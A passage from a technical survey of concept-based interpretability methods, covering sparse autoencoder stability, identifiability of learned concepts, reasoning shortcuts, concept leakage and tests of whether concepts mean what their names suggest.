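$$\text{stability} = \max_{\pi}\ \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} d_i \cdot d'_{\pi(i)},$$

where $d_i$ and $d'_i$ are the concept directions from the two runs, scaled to length 1, and $\pi$ is the matching. A common type of sparse autoencoder scored only about 0.5 on features from an image model. Fel and colleagues interpret this as roughly half the concepts surviving a change of seed, but an average of 0.5 could also mean that every concept changed partly. The individual cosines would distinguish the two cases.

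Concepts that change with the random seed are weak evidence of what a model uses, but they aren't necessarily wrong. *Diverse Concept Proposals for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) introduced a dataset where seven different combinations of concepts all allow accurate classification, so different seeds could find different valid combinations. Conversely, a sparsity limit that is too strict can make concepts stable but wrong by pushing every run towards mixtures.

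Finally, practitioners can run the same procedure on synthetic data with known concepts. For hospital signals, they could add jumps and sustained rises to heart-rate recordings and check whether the model learns a separate concept for each. The added patterns should be correlated where the real ones probably are, because independent patterns would make the test too easy.

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a large test of this kind for sparse autoencoders, with 16,384 known concepts, some correlated and many arranged in hierarchies. One of its measures, *uniqueness*, matches each learned concept to the closest true one and divides the number of different matches by the number of learned concepts, so eight learned concepts with only five different matches score 5/8. Uniqueness can be high even when the matches are poor, so a second measure records the cosine between matched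 concepts. None of the designs tested recovered the concepts perfectly, and the one that recovered them best had poor reconstruction.

In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) trained 200 autoencoders on synthetic data. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but none recovered the full set of concepts. The cosine similarity between a true concept and its best match was typically 0.5 to 0.7, far below the 0.95 threshold for recovery.

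Synthetic data can also show whether better scores on the practitioner's measures of overlap and sparsity go with better recovery of the true concepts. A method that fails when the data suit its assumptions is unlikely to work on real signals. Even a method that succeeds on synthetic data may fail on patients, because their heart rates contain patterns that no one anticipated when creating the data.

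## Whether distinct and sparse concepts are the right ones

Nobody has a list of the true concepts in a hospital record. A practitioner can check that a model's concepts are distinct, that each depends on few readings, and that together they cover the input, but wrong concepts can pass all three checks.

Suppose three lab readings depend on three hidden causes, and each reading is the sum of two causes:

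$$x_1 = s_1 + s_3,\qquad x_2 = s_1 + s_2,\qquad x_3 = s_2 + s_3.$$

A doctor would want to know the causes. A concept extractor could calculate them exactly, since $s_1 = (x_1 + x_2 - x_3)/2$ and the other two have similar formulas. It could also just copy the three readings. The gradient penalties described earlier would compare the two options like this:

| Concepts | Average L1 norm | Average absolute cosine | Can they rebuild the input? |
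|---|---|---|---|
| The three causes | 1.5 | 0.33 | Exactly |
| The three raw readings | 1.0 | 0 | Exactly |

Both penalties favour the raw readings, even though each reading mixes two causes. Larger penalty weights would only strengthen that preference.

### Several sets of concepts that fit the same data

Concepts are *identifiable* if only one set of them fits the data, ignoring differences in order and scale. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved that concepts are not identifiable from unlabelled inputs without further assumptions.

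Suppose the slant $a$ and the thickness $b$ of handwritten digits vary independently, and both follow the same bell curve around zero. Now define

$$u = \frac{a+b}{\sqrt2},\qquad v = \frac{a-b}{\sqrt2}.$$

The quantities $u$ and $v$ are also independent and follow the same bell curve. A decoder that draws digits from $u$ and $v$ can therefore produce the same collection of images as one that uses slant and thickness, and more images wouldn't help to tell the two decoders apart. The theorem extends this to any two or more independent factors that have a probability density. There are infinitely many ways to mix them so that every new concept depends on every old one and the data look the same.

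The theorem covers every possible way of generating data, but Locatello and colleagues acknowledge that real data may have structure that training can exploit. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that some models may naturally converge on the right solution. A penalty is one way to build in an assumption about that structure, but it helps only if the assumption is true.

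### When sparse effects reveal the concepts

Zheng, Ng and Zhang (2022), in *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA*, proved that sparsity can be enough. Their theorem concerns the decoder, which turns concepts into observed values. It makes four main assumptions:

- The concepts are independent, and there are as many observed values as concepts.
- The decoder is smooth and invertible, and its derivatives vary enough from one input to another.
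- For each concept, there is a group of observed values that have only that concept in common.
- The learned decoder has no more non-zero derivatives than the true one.

A model that fits the data under these conditions has the true concepts, up to their order and a change of scale for each.

The lab readings have the required pattern. For example, $x_1$ and $x_2$ have only $s_1$ in common. Six of the true decoder's nine derivatives are non-zero, but all nine are non-zero in the extractor that recovers the causes. A sparse decoder can therefore require a dense extractor, but the sparsity penalty in ProbChecklist acts on the extractor.

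Zheng and colleagues also penalised the extractor's side in their experiments, using the L1 norm instead of a count. Their method still recovered the concepts much better than an unpenalised one on data that met their assumptions. Unlike ProbChecklist, their model also requires the concepts to be independent. This would rule out the raw lab readings, which have a correlation of 0.5 if the causes vary equally. But requiring independence has the drawback seen earlier with heart rate and breathing rate.

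The assumption about numbers also fails for most images, since a model might have 20 concepts for 784 pixels. For this case, Zheng and colleagues proved only that sparsity can rule out one type of wrong answer, similar to the rotated slant and thickness. *Mechanistic Independence* (2025) gives further theoretical support for penalising the decoder's derivatives. But *Disentangling Dynamical Systems* (2026) points out that sparsity can't help if every concept affects every observed value. Lighting, for instance, affects every pixel.

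Other results concern sparsity in the number of concepts each prediction uses. *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity* (2022) proves that a model can recover shared concepts, even correlated ones, by learning many tasks that each depend on only a few of them. *Leveraging sparse and shared feature activations for disentangled representation learning* (2023) states that this kind of sparsity isn't enough when the number of true factors is unknown. ProbChecklist, however, learns a single task, and nobody knows the right number of concepts for hospital data.

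### When perpendicular effects reveal the concepts

*Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer, 2026) defines concepts as factors whose effects on the input are perpendicular. If slant and thickness are concepts in this sense, then for every possible digit, the pixel changes from slightly increasing slant are perpendicular to those from slightly increasing thickness.

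This condition alone isn't enough. We can describe the position of a ball on a field by its distances along two sides, or by its distance and direction from the centre. In both descriptions, changing each quantity separately moves the ball in perpendicular directions. Simon and colleagues therefore also require that every combination of concept values can occur. On a rectangular field, this favours the distances along the sides, because the ball can be farther from the centre towards a corner than in other directions.

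They prove that the two conditions identify the concepts, even when the concepts are correlated. The proof also assumes that the decoder is smooth and invertible, and that no effects appear only when several concepts change together. Earlier results without that last assumption were weaker. In *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, Buchholz, Besserve and Schölkopf (2022) showed only that one can't gradually deform the right solution into a wrong one if its values near the edge of the range stay fixed, so separate wrong solutions could still exist.

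Simon and colleagues tested their theorem by training 720 models on artificial data with three, six or nine factors. All the models fitted the data about equally well, but those with an orthogonality penalty recovered the factors much better, often almost perfectly. Correlated factors were no harder to recover than independent ones.

Another experiment changed variational autoencoders to remove their built-in tendency towards perpendicular effects while keeping the pressure for independence. A score for separating the true factors fell from 0.19 to 0.10 on images of simple shapes, and from 0.53 to 0.18 on coloured three-dimensional scenes.

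These results support the cosine penalty more than the L1 penalty. If a decoder inverts the extractor, perpendicular attributions in the extractor correspond to perpendicular effects in the decoder. But ProbChecklist has no decoder, so its concepts may not preserve enough of the input for this to apply.

Real concepts may not meet the conditions either. In the lab example, the effects of $s_1$ and $s_2$ are $(1,1,0)$ and $(0,1,1)$, which have a cosine of 0.5. "Dog" and "golden retriever" can't occur in every combination. Altitude and temperature fit this condition better because, although they are correlated outdoors, a heated room on a mountain can be both high and warm.

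Nguyen and Fu (2025), in *Diverse Influence Component Analysis*, consider exact orthogonality hard to justify and sparsity too strict. They require only that the concepts influence the observed values in sufficiently different ways. Roughly, each concept needs one value that it strongly raises and another that it strongly lowers. This requires at least two observed values per concept, which images easily provide. Their method maximises a measure of the spread of the decoder's derivatives while limiting their size. The method is closer to the everyday idea of diversity, but it too acts on a decoder.

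### Right answers from the wrong concepts

Task labels provide information that unlabelled images lack, but a model can still predict every label correctly with the wrong concepts. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) uses the term *reasoning shortcut* for concepts that fit the training labels as well as possible but don't match the true concepts.

Suppose a model reads two digit images as numbers from 1 to 3 and adds them up. The training set contains only two kinds of pair, a 1 with a 3 and a 2 with a 2, both labelled 4. Three ways of reading the digits fit perfectly:

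| Image | Correct reading | Swapped reading | Merged reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Given a 1 and a 2, the correct reading gives 3, the swapped one gives 5 and the merged one gives 4. The swapped model can use the same strokes as the correct one, so a gradient penalty can't distinguish them. But a single labelled image of a 1 would identify the correct reading, because the other number must then be 3. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) uses one labelled image per digit in this way. Without such images, a sum of 10 fits nine different pairs of digits.

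If the model also learns how to combine the concepts, swapping two of them is harmless, since the final step can swap them back. But learning this rule also allows many more shortcuts. For predicting whether the sum of two digits from 0 to 4 is odd, *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* counts 64 shortcuts when the rule is fixed and about 100,000 when the model learns it. This favors checklists, which leave only the required count $T$ to choose.

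The same study tested models that received no concept labels. Adding two digits provably has no shortcuts, while predicting whether their sum is odd has many. The table gives F1 scores, where 1 is perfect.

| Model | Sum: label | Sum: concepts | Odd or even: label | Odd or even: concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck model | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| SENN | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.49 |
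| Deep Symbolic Learning | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.07 |

Deep Symbolic Learning, which learns its rule as a table, had a *collapse* score of 0.80 on the second task, as expected if it had merged ten digits into two groups. SENN merged almost none, which the researchers attribute to its more flexible final step rather than its reconstruction term.

Shortcuts matter most when the data change. In another experiment, the training pairs were two even digits, two odd digits, or an odd digit followed by an even one. For these pairs, a model can predict whether the sum is odd by recording each digit as odd (1) or even (0) and subtracting the second value from the first. For a 7 and a 4, the result is 1, so the sum is odd. For a 4 and a 7, the result is −1, which never occurred in training. A concept bottleneck model had a label F1 score of 0.99 on the kinds of pair seen in training and 0.01 on an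 even digit followed by an odd one.

Labelling all the concepts raised the second score only to 0.40, because the model could still learn the wrong rule. Adding direct training on the rule raised it to 0.97. Reconstruction, contrastive learning and a term that spreads out the concept activations did not improve the concept scores, even when combined, although contrastive learning did stop the model from merging digits. The researchers didn't test gradient penalties, but there is little reason to expect these to help. Each image has its own digit concept, so the two concepts already depend on different pixels.

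Another response is to accept that the data can't settle the question. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) argues that a model should be equally uncertain between concepts that the data can't distinguish. One way to do this is to train several deliberately different extractors. In the odd-or-even task, this raised the concept score from 0.07 to 0.30. Most concepts were still wrong, but users could at least treat disagreement between the extractors as a warning.

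### Label information hidden in the activations

Concept leakage can occur even when a concept's name is accurate. Suppose a model's "closed loop" concept has an activation of 0.80 for a 6, 0.85 for an 8 and 0.90 for a 9. A user learns from the name only that the digit has a loop, but the model's next step can use the exact activation to identify the digit.

The pollution forecaster ConceptTS's error rose by about half when the true yes-or-no answers replaced its graded activations. Leakage may not explain all of this increase, because the forecaster had learned to work with graded values. A fairer comparison would retrain the forecasting step on the true answers and then measure the difference in error.

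Rounding limits leakage because a tick can carry at most one bit, while identifying one of ten equally common digits takes about 3.3 bits. But a checklist predicts a yes-or-no label, which also takes at most one bit, so a single tick could carry the whole answer. In a mortality checklist, each concept could become a prediction of whether the patient will die, based on one signal, rather than a description of that signal. These predictions could be distinct and depend on only a few readings each, and the checklist would still predict well.

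Learning concepts without concept labels does not prevent leakage. SENN, BotCL and ProbChecklist have no concept labels, but they use the task's labels to train their concepts, and nothing in the prediction loss stops a concept from becoming a detector for one class. The argument that leakage is a problem only for labelled concepts, because they have a fixed meaning that extra information can go beyond, therefore confuses concept labels with task labels.

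Norrenbrock and colleagues measured how strongly concepts depend on a single class, using bird photographs and models with about five concepts per class. The score was 49% for a sparse classifier built on an ordinary network, 47% for an earlier concept model and 30% for Q-SENN. Q-SENN's equal weights probably help, since they prevent a concept from favouring one of its classes over another. But Q-SENN still scored 30%, so learning concepts without labels for them doesn't remove the problem.

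The reply is stronger for ConceptTime, because task labels don't directly shape its clusters. But the clusters' activations can still carry more information than a user would guess. If someone names a cluster "slow walking", its graded activations may also reveal how slow the walk is, and perhaps who is walking. Even the random directions mentioned earlier, which weren't shaped by any label, allowed accurate predictions when there were many of them. Forming concepts without task labels therefore prevents deliberate training towards the label, but it doesn't ensure that predictions depend only on what the names describe.

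### Different concepts from different runs

Repeated training runs often find different concepts, although they should find the same ones if the concepts are identifiable and training works well. Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 variational autoencoders on seven image datasets, using six methods, six penalty weights for each and 50 random seeds. They scored how well each model separated the true factors. The choice of method explained 37% of the variation in the scores, method and penalty weight together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the other 41%.

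They also found no reliable way to pick out the good runs without knowing the true factors. Reconstruction error and similar measures showed no consistent relationship with the scores. Settings that had done well on one dataset did at least as well as randomly chosen ones on another dataset only 59% of the time, judged by the same score.

Fel and colleagues found similar instability in sparse autoencoders and proposed a remedy, the *archetypal sparse autoencoder*. An ordinary sparse autoencoder can place a concept direction anywhere, even far from any real image's features. The archetypal version makes each direction a weighted average of real data. In the relaxed version, the directions are the rows of

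$$D = WC + \Lambda.$$

Here $C$ contains 32,000 cluster centres from the data, each row of $W$ contains non-negative weights that add up to 1, and $\Lambda$ is a small correction. For example, if a concept has weights of 0.7 and 0.3 on centres at (1, 0) and (0, 1), its direction is (0.7, 0.3) before the correction.

The table compares 2,000 concepts learned from an image model. Stability is the average cosine between matched concepts from different runs. *Coherence* usually means the highest cosine between any two concepts in the same set.

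| Method | Variation explained | Stability | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k autoencoder | 89.5% | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| L1 autoencoder | 83.9% | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Convex matrix factorisation | 55.5% | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Relaxed archetypal autoencoder | 89.3% | 0.93 | 0.97 |

The archetypal version was as stable as the older factorisation method and rebuilt the features almost as well as the top-k autoencoder. But its concepts were less distinct by this measure, because at least two were near duplicates. A good match in another run is also easier to find when directions are crowded together, which may explain some of the higher stability.

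The starting point may also affect stability. In the published code outline, each concept starts at one of the cluster centres, so if the runs shared centres, they also started from the same concepts. Repeating the comparison with different starting weights would show how much of the stability comes from the constraint itself.

Fel and colleagues also tested whether the concepts were correct. They made 12 sets of collages, each collage showing four objects from a collection of 9 to 20, and trained autoencoders with one concept per object in the collection. For each object, they found the concept and threshold that best predicted whether the object was present. Average accuracy across four image models was 94% to 96% for the relaxed archetypal version and 81% to 83% for the top-k version. Always answering "absent" would be right 56% of the time with nine objects and 80% with 20, so the top-k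 result is less impressive than it sounds. The archetypal concepts were clearly better, but both versions were given the right number of concepts, which nobody knows for real images.

Stable concepts can still be wrong. For example, a model that copied the three lab readings would learn the same concepts in every run, but each concept would mix two causes.

### What people can do with the concepts

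De Felice and colleagues distinguish *structural opacity*, where we don't know how a model computes its answer, from *semantic opacity*, where we can't relate its variables to anything meaningful. Sparsity mainly helps with structural opacity. Makhija and colleagues likewise acknowledge that the meaning of a learned checklist concept can be unclear, even though the checklist is simple.

Distinct concepts do seem to be easier to match with human ones. On the bird photographs, Norrenbrock and colleagues scored how well each model's concepts aligned with attributes that people had labelled:

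| Model | Diversity | Alignment with attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse classifier on ordinary features | 46.7% | 1.0 |
| Earlier concept model | 67.2% | 1.9 |
| Q-SENN | 78.1% | 2.2 |

Diversity and alignment rise together, but diversity may not be the cause because the models also differ in other ways. A concept bottleneck model had a higher alignment score, 3.0, with a diversity of only 71.0%. Training on the attribute labels gave it an advantage, but its result shows that the most distinct concepts aren't necessarily the most meaningful.

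Studies with people give mixed results. In the BotCL study, people disagreed about the bird concepts only slightly more often than about regions the researchers marked by hand, so how people describe birds probably caused much of the disagreement. The gap was much larger for digits.

People can agree on a name for a concept and still be wrong. If a concept detects blue backgrounds and most of its example images show seabirds, everyone might call it "seabird". The participants who looked for the odd one out among LCBM's example images could likewise have succeeded by noticing something the other images shared that wasn't what the concept detects.

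A stronger test would give people a concept's name and ask them to predict the concept's activation on new inputs. For a checklist, predicting the output from the ticks takes only counting, but predicting the ticks from the patient's chart is harder. If a clinician could predict each of eight ticks correctly 90% of the time, and the errors were independent, all eight predictions would be right only 43% of the time.

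In the closest study, described earlier, people's trust followed the precision of the active concepts much more closely than their sparsity. This suggests that people notice wrong concepts, at least when the concepts have names and the image is familiar. The finding may not apply to an unnamed pattern in a blood-pressure trace.

Norrenbrock and colleagues cite two studies, from 2021 and 2022, which found that prototype networks measure similarity differently from how people judge it. A user who sees why two pictures look alike may therefore still be wrong about why the model matched them.

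### Whether a concept reacts only where it should

A *locality test* checks a concept by changing the input. If a concept represents the bar at the top of a 7, removing the bar should lower the concept's activation, and changing the rest of the image should have little effect.

Suppose every 7 in the training set has a speck in one corner from a faulty scanner. One concept measures the average brightness of the 40 pixels in the 7's bar, and another measures the brightness of the single pixel with the speck. The first has 40 derivatives of 1/40 and the second has one derivative of 1, so both have an L1 norm of 1 and the sparsity penalty does not favor the bar. A locality test would identify the second concept as a speck detector, because removing the speck would deactivate it.

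The edited bird photographs described earlier are a test of this kind. Without the edits, the larger top-k autoencoders would have looked better than the smaller ones, because their concepts matched the labels more closely.

For signals, a useful test is to move an event in time and check whether the concept still detects it. ProbChecklist's heart-rate concept for hours 11 to 16 would probably fail this test because it reacts to too narrow a range of times.

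A locality test doesn't show what a concept means. In the odd-or-even experiments, the models processed each digit image separately, so a concept for one image couldn't depend on the other. The concepts were perfectly local in that sense, but some had F1 scores below 0.1.

A concept can also be right even if it uses distant parts of the input. Fel and colleagues found one that was active on barbers but not on their clients. The model probably has to use the rest of the scene to tell the two apart, such as who is standing and who is holding the scissors. A test that hid everything except the barber might make the concept inactive, even though the concept was right.
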